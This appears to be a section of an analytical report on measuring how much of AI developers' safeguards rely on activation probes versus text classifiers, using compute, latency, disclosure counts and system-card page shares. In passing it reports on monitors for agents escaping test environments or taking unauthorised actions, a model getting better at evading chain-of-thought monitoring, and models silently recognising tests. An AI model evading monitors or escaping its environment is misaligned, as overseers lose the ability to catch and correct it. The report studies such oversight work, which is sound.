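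A rise in the probe's share is also ambiguous. The share rises when escalation falls, and a developer can reduce escalation by building a better probe or by raising the threshold so high that the probe misses attacks. The developer could also raise the share by running redundant copies of the probe. At 5.5 percent escalation, about 1,170 copies would bring the share to one half. This would double safeguard compute, but the total is now so small that the developer might not mind.

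### What happened to Anthropic's bill

Cunningham and colleagues report the compute overhead of four successive systems, setting the oldest at 100.

| System | First stage of the cascade | Relative compute overhead | Internals-based share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | None | 100 | 0 |
| Single exchange classifier | None | 150 | 0 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Extra-small classifier | 27.8 | 0 |
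| Production system | Linear probe | 3.5 | About 0.1% or less |

Some of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from newer classifiers and a more efficient pipeline. The fall from 27.8 to 3.5 is easier to trace. In the third system, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per token as the second-stage one, but it processed everything, while the second stage processed about a tenth. The first stage therefore took 77 percent of the compute. Removing it saved about 21 of the 24.3 points and left 6.4 for the second stage. Cutting escalation from 10 to 5.5 percent saved the remaining 3 or so, bringing the total to 3.5. That is already the whole published figure, so the probe's own compute is too small to show after rounding.

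A text classifier used 77 percent of the safeguard compute for a job that a probe now does with about 0.1 percent of a much smaller total. The share used by text-based safeguards fell only from 100 percent to about 99.9 percent while the total fell eightfold, so anyone tracking only the share would have missed the biggest change in the system.

Anthropic puts the first generation of classifiers at 23.7 percent of the protected model's compute and the new system at roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. These percentages agree fairly well with the 3.5 percent figure, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is 0.8. But they depend on which model the safeguards protect. The same probe and classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that took less compute to run.

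### OpenAI's 20 percent

The other large public figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the share varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. Activation classifiers run on every sampled token and escalate concerns to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. OpenAI did not break the 20 percent down by stage.

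An outsider can still roughly estimate the classifiers' share. Based on the Gemma figures, an all-layer linear probe uses less than 0.001 percent as much compute as the 27B model it reads. If OpenAI's activation classifiers are linear probes of similar relative size, they account for about 0.004 percent of monitoring compute. More elaborate classifiers could use a hundred times as much and still stay below 1 percent.

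OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from the end of October, appears to be the more detailed post that OpenAI promised. It names four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes pass. This can reveal what the probes miss, but it means escalation can never drop below about 5 percent. With compute requirements like those in the Gemma example, the probes' share of safeguard compute would then stay below 0.1 percent however accurate they became. Some internal traffic goes straight to the reviewer, so the probes' share there is zero.

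The 20 percent is overhead added to the monitored work alone, so it is a sixth of that work's combined total (20 out of 120). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* wrongly equates it with a fifth of a computing cluster. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson's statement that the figure reflects internal research, so it doesn't measure the compute needed to protect public traffic. The figure may also be out of date, because monitoring had spread to most internal and external deployment settings by the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) in November.

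OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent cover different jobs. OpenAI's investigators look for agents that break out of their test environments, while Anthropic's cascade screens for people seeking help with weapons. The first job takes more compute whichever company does it, because it involves reading long records of tool use, so the figures don't show that OpenAI monitors twenty times as hard as Anthropic.

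### Counting the compute a probe avoids

If probes score low on compute share because they use little compute, one fix is to credit them with the compute they save. Compute avoided is the compute an equally protective stack would need without the probe, minus the compute the actual stack uses. This measure at least has the right sign for Anthropic's production system, where adding the probe reduced compute by 24.3 points on the scale above.

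The probe's estimated saving varies by a factor of six depending on the baseline. The 24.3-point saving assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have kept its older cascade. Without any first stage, the second-stage classifier would have to read everything. That would take about 64 points, working back from the cascade's compute figures (or 50, using the threefold compute reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this classifier), so the probe saves about 60. Against the single exchange classifier the saving is 146.5 points, although much of that comes from the newer classifiers and pipeline. A developer who wants a big number can therefore choose a wasteful baseline that nobody would run. Evaluators could limit this by fixing the baseline in advance, preferably as the best text-only cascade that the developer has operated.

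Comparisons of compute savings would also have to hold protection constant, since switching off every safeguard would save the most compute. Anthropic's live tests were too small to establish that the last two systems protect equally well. On recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade of probe and classifier could beat the small classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. But the production system escalates 5.5 percent of its traffic, so it uses only about 18 times less compute than sending everything to the classifier would. Kramár and colleagues' fiftyfold saving for Gemini also comes from a test set, and it might shrink in the same way on live traffic.

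Outsiders can calculate compute avoided for Anthropic, which published relative compute requirements and escalation rates, but not for OpenAI, which gave no baseline for its 20 percent figure. Even a perfect calculation would measure the effect of low-compute screening in general, whether or not it uses model internals. By the same calculation, the extra-small text classifier in Anthropic's older cascade avoided about 36 points without reading the protected model's activations.

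Compute avoided is connected to safety in one way that compute share is not, because a developer can use the saved compute to improve its safeguards. With as much compute as the older cascade used, Anthropic could run a second-stage classifier that uses about eight times as much compute as the present one, which might catch attacks that the present one misses.

### Latency and memory

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists a monitor's costs as latency, memory, review burden and intervention loss, but doesn't list computation separately. Latency is probably the most useful of these for judging protection. A probe's score is ready almost as soon as the model has processed a token, so the system can stop an answer halfway through, whereas a monitor that reads finished transcripts may arrive too late. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal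 coding agents had covered tens of millions of task records, but it checked actions after the agents had taken them. Lower latency could eventually allow checks before the agents act. By August, OpenAI was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its system flagging something concerning, which is quick for an investigation but slow for stopping an agent that is already inside someone's server.

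Users can time the pauses in an answer, but not how long an internal alert takes. The usual measure, the delay a safeguard adds for the user, is easy to game, because a developer can run a slow monitor in the background that adds no delay but prevents nothing. Measuring the time from the first harmful step to the intervention would avoid this problem, but only the developer has the logs.

Probes also need much less memory than a separate classifier model. The example probe has about 188,000 weights, which fit into less than half a megabyte at two bytes each. In live use, Anthropic's probe keeps only a running average between tokens, so it needs almost no working memory. Gemma 3 4B's weights take up 8 gigabytes, and the total rises to 12.7 gigabytes with the key-value cache for a text of about 33,000 tokens. The developer has to keep at least one copy of the classifier loaded even if very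 little traffic reaches it.

The advantage reverses when a developer wants to keep the activations. At two bytes per number, the activations from all layers for one 10,000-token exchange would take up about 3.8 gigabytes, while the text would take up a few dozen kilobytes. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving activations out of the processor's fast memory during probe development was such a bottleneck that it made more sense to recompute them. An auditor who wanted to try a new probe on last month's traffic would thus have to run the protected model again, and the compute for that run isn't counted as part of operating the probe.

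Memory use is mostly visible only inside the company, and a share of memory is at least as easy to change as a share of compute. Storing Gemma 3 4B's weights at lower precision shrinks them from 8 gigabytes to 2.6. If that model were the classifier, the probe's share of the memory for weights would roughly triple without any change to the probe.

### Training, red-teaming and engineering time

Most of the compute a developer uses for a probe goes into training it. The developer has to run the labelled examples through the protected model, which in the Gemma example takes about 51 billion operations per token. The trained probe uses 377,000 operations per live token, so it would have to score about 136,000 live tokens for each training token before running it took as much compute as training it, even if the developer went through the data only once. For a fine-tuned external classifier, the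 corresponding number is about three, because a training step takes roughly three times as much compute as a normal pass through the same model.

Including training therefore raises the probe's share of compute, most of all for a model with little traffic. The size of the increase depends on how many tokens the developer spreads the training compute over and how it attributes shared work. For example, the compute for the large classifier that labelled the training data for Anthropic's probe could count toward the probe, the text-based safeguards, or research. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that the probe needed only about a quarter of the full training set and that several designs can train on the same activations at once, but only the developer could calculate the total. It could also inflate the probe's share by retraining more often than necessary or by counting general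 interpretability research as part of the safeguard.

Red-teaming is even harder to divide. The 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system tested the probe and the classifier together, so splitting the hours between them again raises the problem of dividing credit between overlapping layers. Outsiders can see the hours only if the developer publishes them, and a developer can easily accumulate hours by using unskilled attackers.

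The probe's share of engineering time appears much larger than its share of compute. Anthropic's list of contributions names three core contributors to the probe, and three people for the exchange classifiers and the two-stage cascade. By that crude count, the probe took half of the core development effort but uses about a thousandth of the running compute. Another 12 people, along with two of the probe's core contributors, worked on infrastructure for probes and classifiers, which the list doesn't separate. Their work is part of the protection, since Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks. OpenAI mentions "substantial engineering work" on securing its research environments but gives no hours or headcounts. Author lists are public, but they don't show how long anyone worked, and a company can change them by moving names from one heading to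 another. Staff time also measures difficulty as much as importance. A team that struggles with a bad probe for a year will score higher than one that gets a good probe working in a month.

### Charging the probe for the model's own work

All these figures arguably understate the probe's compute, because the probe depends on activations that the protected model used a lot of compute to produce. Perhaps part of that compute should count as the probe's. The table shows the probe's share in the Gemma example, at 5.5 percent escalation, under different accounting rules.

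| What the probe pays for | Probe's share of safeguard compute |
|---|---|
| Its own operations only | 0.09% |
| Its own operations and 1% of the protected model's | 54% |
| Its own operations and all of the protected model's | 99% |
| A separate 4B model that reads all traffic to supply the activations | 95% |

Only the accounting changes in the second and third rows. There is no correct percentage of the model's computation to attribute to the probe, so a developer who wants a higher share can pick a higher percentage. For a developer deciding whether to add a probe, the right amount to attribute is zero, because the model would have done the same computation anyway to answer the user.

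The last row is different because the extra model actually runs. Rakuten's filter uses probes on a sidecar model, and the sidecar's computation should be counted because the company runs that model only for the filter. But counting it creates another way to get a high score. A developer could raise the internals-based share from a thousandth to nearly everything by moving a probe from the protected model to a sidecar, even though this would use far more compute and might detect less.

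Safeguards that aren't internals-based can also reuse the model's work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The KV cache already stores the model's calculations for the earlier text, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

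Self-assessment is best classed as a text-based safeguard, since the model reads an instruction and writes a verdict. It uses the model's internal cache, but so does every answer the model gives. If an exchange has 10,000 tokens and the assessment adds 100, then with the Gemma figures the 27B model would need about 5 trillion operations for the assessment, against 80 trillion for a 4B classifier that read the whole exchange. If a developer replaced such a classifier with self-assessment, any probe's share of safeguard compute would rise about sixteenfold even though the probe had not changed. If part of the protected model's computation were counted toward the probe, it would also have to be counted toward self-assessment, because both depend on it.

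## Published documents: counting disclosed techniques

Developers keep most figures on safeguard compute private, but anyone can read what they publish about their safeguards. One simple metric is the number of internals-based safeguards a developer says it runs, divided by the total number of safeguards it names. An outsider could calculate this in an afternoon without the developer's help. But safeguards have no natural unit, so the result depends on how the developer words its list and how the person counting divides it into separate safeguards.

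### Two lists from OpenAI

In the summary of its GPT-5.6 card, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI describes four layers: training the models to be safe, activation classifiers, scanning that blocks unsafe outputs in real time, and automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. Only the activation classifiers are internals-based, so the share is 25 percent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI listed three layers against cyber abuse: refusals, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption. None is identified by name as internals-based, so the share is zero.

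OpenAI doesn't seem to have dropped the technique in between; the classifiers had become part of a broader item. The next paragraph of the September post mentions activation classifiers among the improvements to GPT-5.6's system-level stack, and OpenAI presents Astra's safeguards as building on those improvements.

Explicit counting rules make the problem easier to see. A lumping rule merges safeguards within each list that act at the same stage, whether during training, while the model answers, or afterwards. This puts activation classifiers in the same group as text scanners, so the rule also needs a way to classify mixed groups. A splitting rule counts every mechanism that OpenAI describes separately in the card's six-point summary and the whole September post.

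| Counting rule | GPT-5.6 summary (July) | *Path to Astra* (September) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own list | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Lumping, mixed group counted as text-based | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Lumping, mixed group counted as internals-based | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Splitting | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Splitting, with activation classifiers counted once per risk domain | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

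The fifth item in the July summary is restricted access to the most sensitive capabilities. The ten techniques counted in the September post are refusals, activation classifiers, other system-level classifiers, offline detection, threat disruption, a stricter boundary on model behaviour for higher-risk accounts, wider-context monitoring of high-risk users, alignment training, monitors that check reasoning and actions, and restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities. Other coders could reasonably count nine or twelve. The last row assumes that the "sensitive domains" in the July summary are biology and cybersecurity, while the September post mentions only cyber abuse.

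Each document therefore gives a share from 0 to 33 percent. The share also depends on the model. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to Luna, the cheapest of the family, so Luna's share is zero under every rule.

Other OpenAI texts from the same period give different counts. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company named three reinforcing safeguards (monitoring, alignment and security), with activation classifiers as a detail of the first. In October, NDTV Profit reported four monitoring layers, the first of them activation probes. In November, OpenAI summarised its approach as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Counting the internals-based items in each list from July to November gives 1 of 4, 0 of 3, 0 of 3, 1 of 4 and 0 of 4. The technique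 seems to disappear, return and disappear again, mostly because OpenAI was describing different parts of its work at different levels of detail. The name also changed from "activation classifiers" to "activation probes", so a search for either term alone would miss some of the documents.

### How reliable disclosure counts are

The closest precedent is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project in which university researchers score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 85.2 percent of the answers. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

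κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The researchers reported a kappa of 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 55 percent. Scorers agreed on 85.3 percent of answers for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and on 89.4 percent for the next edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

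That level of agreement is respectable, but coders counting safeguards would probably agree less often. The index has a fixed list of questions, and its designers chose yes-or-no scoring partly to reduce subjectivity and overlap. Someone counting safeguards has to decide what the items are before classifying them. The lists are also short. If two coders disagreed about each item as often as the index's scorers did, and independently for each item, they would disagree about at least one item on a five-item list between 43 and 55 percent of the time. Reclassifying one of the five items would move the share by 20 percentage points, compared with the one point that a changed answer moves a company's index score.

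Disclosures can also be hard to find. For six companies that submitted no report of their own, including Anthropic, Wan and colleagues searched public documents by hand and with an AI agent. For each company, the agent found information the human team had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 questions, and missed information the team had found on 4 to 16. It also retrieved material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people still had to check its results.

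When the researchers then sent all 13 companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 questions each. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average, nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.7. Some of the added information was new, so not all of the increase came from disclosures the researchers had missed. Still, a count based only on published documents can easily miss safeguards that a company would be willing to describe if asked.

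Trends are even harder to interpret. The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies for reports, then fell to about 41 after they rewrote the questions. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, and they identify companies that stopped disclosing some information, but stricter questions may explain part of the fall. Counting safeguards in differently organised documents has the same weakness, without even a few fixed questions to compare across years.

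The index also provides some evidence about validity. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they added during training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well they worked. No company published enough for outsiders to reproduce such an evaluation. For most of the companies that list their mitigations, readers therefore can't tell which ones matter.

### Which way the biases push

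Developers write more about new methods than old ones. In the July summary, OpenAI explains what the activation classifiers monitor and when they intervene, but its only sentence on training is "The models are trained to be safe". A new technique may also get its own research paper. This emphasis on new methods raises the internals-based share around the time a developer introduces probes, but it can lower the share later. By September, for example, the new development was Astra's improved refusals, and activation classifiers were mentioned as background.

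Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic described its two-stage system, in which a probe screens all traffic, as the core innovation of its new safeguards. In the executive summaries of its September system cards, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5, it uses the terms "classifiers" and "safeguards", which could refer to detectors that read text, activations or both. A coder can't tell from these summaries whether the January system is still running, and might miss a probe by counting them all as text-based.

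Secrecy mostly causes runtime detectors to be undercounted, because developers have good reason to hide details that would help attackers avoid them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the scope of its redactions. Refusals are much harder to hide, since any user can trigger one. So secrecy probably lowers the share of probes relative to trained-in behaviour, but it could raise or lower their share relative to text-based detectors.

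Anthropic began using self-assessment, a text-based safeguard in which Claude assesses its own conversations, in June 2026, but Zhang and colleagues didn't introduce it publicly until October. By then it had revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. A count of Anthropic's published safeguards in September would have left it out and so overstated the internals-based share.

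A company's silence about a safeguard is generally weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't exist. Wan and colleagues cite a study in which 11 of 16 companies with voluntary security commitments had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described such protections, and some made new disclosures because the researchers had asked.

The way a developer divides up its probes can distort the share more than either of these. OpenAI uses activation classifiers against misuse and also, as Help Net Security reported, to watch its own models for unauthorised actions, which makes one technique or two safeguards. Anthropic's probe covers four kinds of weapon, and a generous coder could count those as four domains. If a developer lists its probes k times alongside m other safeguards, the share is

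k / (k + m)

If a stack has one probe and four other safeguards, probes make up 20 percent of the count. Listing the probe four times, once per domain, raises that share to 50 percent, while splitting every safeguard the same way would keep it at 20 percent. Developers often describe probes by target and refusals in general terms, so it is easy to distort the share by accidentally splitting probes and leaving refusals whole.

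Counting retired techniques currently lowers the internals-based share. Anthropic's January post describes a probe, an exchange classifier and Claude's built-in safety training, and only the probe is internals-based, so the share is one in three. The post also describes an input classifier, an output classifier and a lightweight first-stage classifier, which the new system replaced. Including these lowers the share to one in six. The effect could reverse over time, because developers have to rebuild probes for each new model, and descriptions of old probes will accumulate.

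Counting research as deployment inflates the share of internals-based methods. Kramár and colleagues describe eight kinds of probe, including two that an automated search designed, but on live use they say only that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed in "user-facing instances of Gemini". A careless coder could record eight deployed techniques when there may be only one in use. This error is more likely for probes than for, say, account bans, because probes are a popular research subject.

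These biases have no reason to cancel out, and their net direction probably changes from year to year.

### A coding rule

A stricter rule can remove some of these errors. Under the rule proposed here, a safeguard counts only if it passes four tests:

1. The developer names the method specifically enough to establish what it reads or changes.
2. The developer states that the safeguard runs in a deployed system.
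3. The developer gives the model and a date. The publication date will do if the safeguard was running by then, but a family name such as Claude or Gemini won't, because a probe works with only one model.
4. The developer states what the safeguard is for.

Each method counts once, however many risk domains it covers, and the same tests apply to training and text-based safeguards. Items that fail a test go into a second, lenient count if the developer presents them as part of its own stack. Wan and colleagues similarly tightened their criteria because earlier editions of the index had given companies credit for uninformative disclosures, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation".

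Here is the rule applied to Anthropic's January post, the abstract and introduction of the Google DeepMind paper, and the summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card.

| | Anthropic (January 2026) | Google DeepMind (January 2026) | OpenAI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method named | Linear probe | Misuse mitigation probes | Activation classifiers |
| Deployment stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini, no version given | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra |
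| Function | Screening for weapons-related misuse | Detecting cyber misuse | Stopping unsafe answers in sensitive domains |
| Strict share | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 0 (undefined) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Lenient share | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Google's probes fail the third test because Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't say which Gemini version the deployed probes run on. Their paper is about probes and lists no other deployed safeguards, so the lenient count is 100 percent. That figure doesn't measure how much of Google's stack uses internals. OpenAI's real-time scanning and its cross-conversation systems fail the first test because OpenAI describes what they look for but not what input they use.

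The strict rule excludes Claude's built-in safety training, which fails the third test because Anthropic mentions it only for Claude in general. Developers describe routine safeguards vaguely, so these safeguards fail the tests, and the rule brings back the novelty bias it was supposed to limit. One remedy is to add trained-in refusals to every stack by default. The strict shares then become one in three for Anthropic and OpenAI, and zero for Google. This is more sensible, but part of the denominator then comes from the coder's background knowledge instead of the documents.

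Coders would also have to record which configuration of a model they mean, because one company can have at least three stacks at once. In September, Anthropic released one model both as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The contents list of the *Risk Report* includes further layers for internal deployments, such as offline monitoring, sandboxing and "blocking classifiers".

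The denominators are so small that the coded entries are more useful than the ratio. The entries show that by July 2026 all three developers had publicly claimed to use probes on deployed models, and they show what each developer left out. Such a register would be fairly dependable if two coders worked independently and the company could then correct their entries, which is how the index's researchers already work.

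### Equal weights

Disclosure counts misstate the importance of probes mainly because they give every safeguard the same weight, even when the coding is perfect. In the earlier example of a stack with only refusals and a probe, the internals-based share is 50 percent for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, although removing the probe would reduce protection almost five times as much for Sol as for Astra. The runtime share is also 50 percent for Anthropic's production system, which has two runtime detectors, one of them a probe. Yet that probe scores all of the traffic and uses about a thousandth of the safeguard compute.

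The count doesn't change when a safeguard gets weaker, either. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later OpenAI system card, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The monitor is still one item on the list for either model, so the probe's share would stay the same even though the stack might now depend on the probe more.

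This also makes the metric one of the easiest to game. In September, OpenAI could have raised its share from 0 of 3 to 1 of 4 by adding one accurate sentence that listed activation classifiers separately. Outsiders who repeat the arithmetic still can't tell whether a listed detector does anything useful.

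## Published documents: the share of system-card space

This metric is the share of a system card, or of its safeguards chapter, that covers internals-based methods, measured in pages or words. Unlike a count of named techniques, it gives more weight to a method discussed at length than to one mentioned in passing. Going by section headings, these methods take up roughly 2 to 7 percent of recent Anthropic cards. But almost all of that space covers white-box analysis done before release, and without it the share is close to zero.

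### How a content analysis works

Content analysis is the standard social science method for turning text into numbers. Researchers choose a unit, such as the word, paragraph or page, and write a codebook that defines the categories and explains how to handle hard cases. Two coders then apply the codebook to the same text independently. The researchers calculate an agreement statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, before resolving the coders' differences.

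The choice of unit can affect the measured share more than any disagreement between coders. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card with a six-point summary of about 515 words. The clause on activation classifiers has 27 words, or 5 percent of the summary. The whole numbered point that contains it, which also covers training, text scanning and checks across conversations, has 96 words, or 19 percent.

A codebook for system cards needs at least four categories: internals-based safeguards in live use, white-box analysis before release, text-based safeguards, and everything else. It also needs a warning that "internal" does not always refer to a model's internals. A keyword search for the word would find "Internal deployment monitoring" in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card, which covers monitoring of the model's behavior when it is used inside the company, and "Internal model use survey" in the Opus 4.5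 card, which is a staff questionnaire.

Raw agreement overstates coders' reliability when the subject is rare. Suppose a card has 1,000 paragraphs and two coders each mark 50 as being about internals, with 35 in common. They agree on 97 percent of paragraphs, but kappa is only 0.68. Both would report a share of 5 percent, even though each marked 15 paragraphs that the other didn't, so matching totals are weak evidence of reliable coding.

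### A count from the tables of contents

Anyone can make a rougher count from a card's table of contents. The count includes a section if its heading, or the heading above it, mentions white-box analysis, interpretability, or internal activations, features or representations. A section's length is the next section's starting page minus its own. The card's length is the page number of the last entry in the contents.

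Sections on mitigations or real-time safeguards are harder to classify because they may describe probes, text classifiers or both. The table gives each section a range, from zero if none of it is about probes to its full length if all of it is.

| Card | Last page listed | White-box analysis (pages) | Possible production material (pages) | Share with white-box analysis | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
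| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 153 | 11 | 0 | 7.2% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 211 | 12 | 0 | 5.7% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 246 | 13 | 0 to 1 | 5.3 to 5.7% | 0 to 0.4% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 193 | 5 | 0 to 2 | 2.6 to 3.6% | 0 to 1.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 210 | 4 | 0 to 1 | 1.9 to 2.4% | 0 to 0.5% |
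| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 79 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.5% | 0 to 2.5% |

The contents pages list only where sections start, so each block of white-box material could be up to a page longer or shorter than the table shows. That error could account for the difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but not for the much larger drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

Some sections of the Opus 4.5 card are hard to classify from their headings. "Non-assistant persona sampling" comes under an interpretability heading, but its name suggests that researchers sampled text from the model. "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception" could be about activations or behaviour. The table excludes both sections. Including them and a second section on persona sampling would raise the count from 11 pages to 17 and the share to 11 percent.

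Counting pages by heading can also miss relevant material. The abstract of the Opus 4.6 card lists activation oracles and attribution graphs among Anthropic's tools, but neither term appears in the table of contents. Some of this work is probably in the 22 pages of case studies and targeted evaluations. Counting all 22 pages would raise the share from 5.7 to 16 percent, and only a full reading could narrow that range.

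The web version of the GPT-6 Astra card has no page numbers, so it is better to measure the share in words than in pages. OpenAI doesn't mention activation classifiers, probes or white-box analysis in the seven-point overview at the start, so their share of the overview is zero. That figure is a poor guide to what runs alongside the model, because OpenAI bases Astra's external misalignment monitoring on its internal system, which was already using activation classifiers in August.

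In each of these cards, some other subject takes up more space than internals-based methods, whichever column one uses. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gives 19 pages to its automated behavioural audit, which tests how the model acts in simulated situations, and five to white-box analysis. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives seven pages to evaluations of the model's chain of thought and at most two to activation classifiers.

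### Assessment before release and safeguards in production

The abstract of the Opus 4.6 card and the summary of the GPT-5.6 card each have 27 words about internals, which is 11 percent of Anthropic's abstract and 5 percent of OpenAI's summary. Anthropic's share is larger, but its 27 words are about tools for investigating a model, while OpenAI's describe a detector that can stop an answer while a user is waiting for it.

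Most of the white-box material in Anthropic's cards covers such investigative tools. In feature monitoring, researchers run the model on test conversations and record which features activate, for example to look for signs of deception. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An attribution graph traces which internal features contributed to a particular output. This group also includes steering experiments that suppress a model's internal representation of being tested.

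A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that this method helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours during the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. It also revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so.

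A coder can distinguish the two kinds of material by asking whether switching the method off would change how the system handles the next user's request. Switching off a production probe would change it, while switching off an activation oracle would only leave the developer knowing less about the model.

This test can be hard to apply from headings alone. The table counts "Large-scale monitoring of internal activations", a two-page section in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card, as assessment because it comes under "White-box analyses of model internals" in the alignment assessment, though its heading sounds like it describes a live detector. Moving it to the other column would raise the card's share without white-box analysis from at most 0.4 percent to about 1 percent.

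Excluding white-box analysis reverses the comparison between the companies. With it, every Anthropic card except the latest gives a clearly larger share of its space to internals than the GPT-5.6 card does, and the latest gives about the same share. Without it, the GPT-5.6 card has the highest upper estimate. The gap is wider if the share is calculated from the safeguards chapter alone. Up to two of the roughly ten pages on safeguards in the GPT-5.6 card cover activation classifiers, so the share could be as high as 20 percent. None of the five Anthropic cards has a heading about internals in its "Safeguards and harmlessness" chapter, which mostly tests the model's own behaviour.

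Anthropic's figures are near zero partly because of where it publishes information. The Opus 5 card says that separate Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's models and discuss mitigations in depth, while a system card concentrates on one model and what has changed. A researcher who counted only system cards would miss much of what Anthropic says about its production stack.

The trend in card space is also misleading. White-box analysis fell from 7 percent of the Opus 4.5 card to 2 percent of the Fable 5.1 card, which would suggest that internals were becoming less important to Anthropic. Between the two cards, however, Anthropic announced its most important production use of internals, a probe that screens all traffic.

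### What else moves the number

Longer cards lower the white-box share even when the amount of white-box analysis grows. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the white-box material grew from 11 pages to 13, but the cards grew by 61 percent, so the share fell by about a quarter. According to kingjinsight, a personal blog, the Opus 4.7 card ran to 232 pages and covered nine areas of risk and capability, each with its own evaluation methods. Each new area reduces the share left for the others. After Opus 4.8, the white-box material became shorter. As a share of the alignment chapter alone, it fell from 21 percent in the Opus 4.5 card to 8 percent in the Fable 5.1 card.

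Changes in what a card covers have a similar effect. Anthropic's previous five cards had no dedicated capabilities chapter, but the Opus 4.5 card has one that runs 22 pages. Without it, the white-box share would be 8.4 percent instead of 7.2. In a comparison with earlier cards, internals would therefore lose share to benchmark results, which have nothing to do with safeguards.

Appendices and figures matter more when space is measured in pages. The Opus 4.6 card has seven pages of extra figures from the behavioural audit, more than half the length of its white-box material. The Opus 4.8 card has six pages of questions from model welfare interviews. A word count would largely exclude the figures but include all the questions. It would also reduce the measured share of any white-box section that presents its results mainly as charts.

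Differences in card length make comparisons between companies even less reliable. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasts OpenAI's shorter cards with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". The same four-page section on probes would make up 5 percent of the GPT-5.6 card but only 2 percent of the Opus 5 card.

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. Anthropic added a page of corrections to a later copy of the Opus 4.6 card, which moved the white-box sections back a page without changing their length. OpenAI made larger changes to the Astra card within four weeks, expanding the discussion of limitations in its alignment tests, removing a chart, and adding appendices on two more models (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents.

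A coder can count those appendices as part of the Astra card, which lowers the share of everything already in it, or as separate cards, which gives a product launch documented in a few pages the same weight as one documented in 200. Either choice is defensible, but the coder has to make it in advance and record the version and date of every card.

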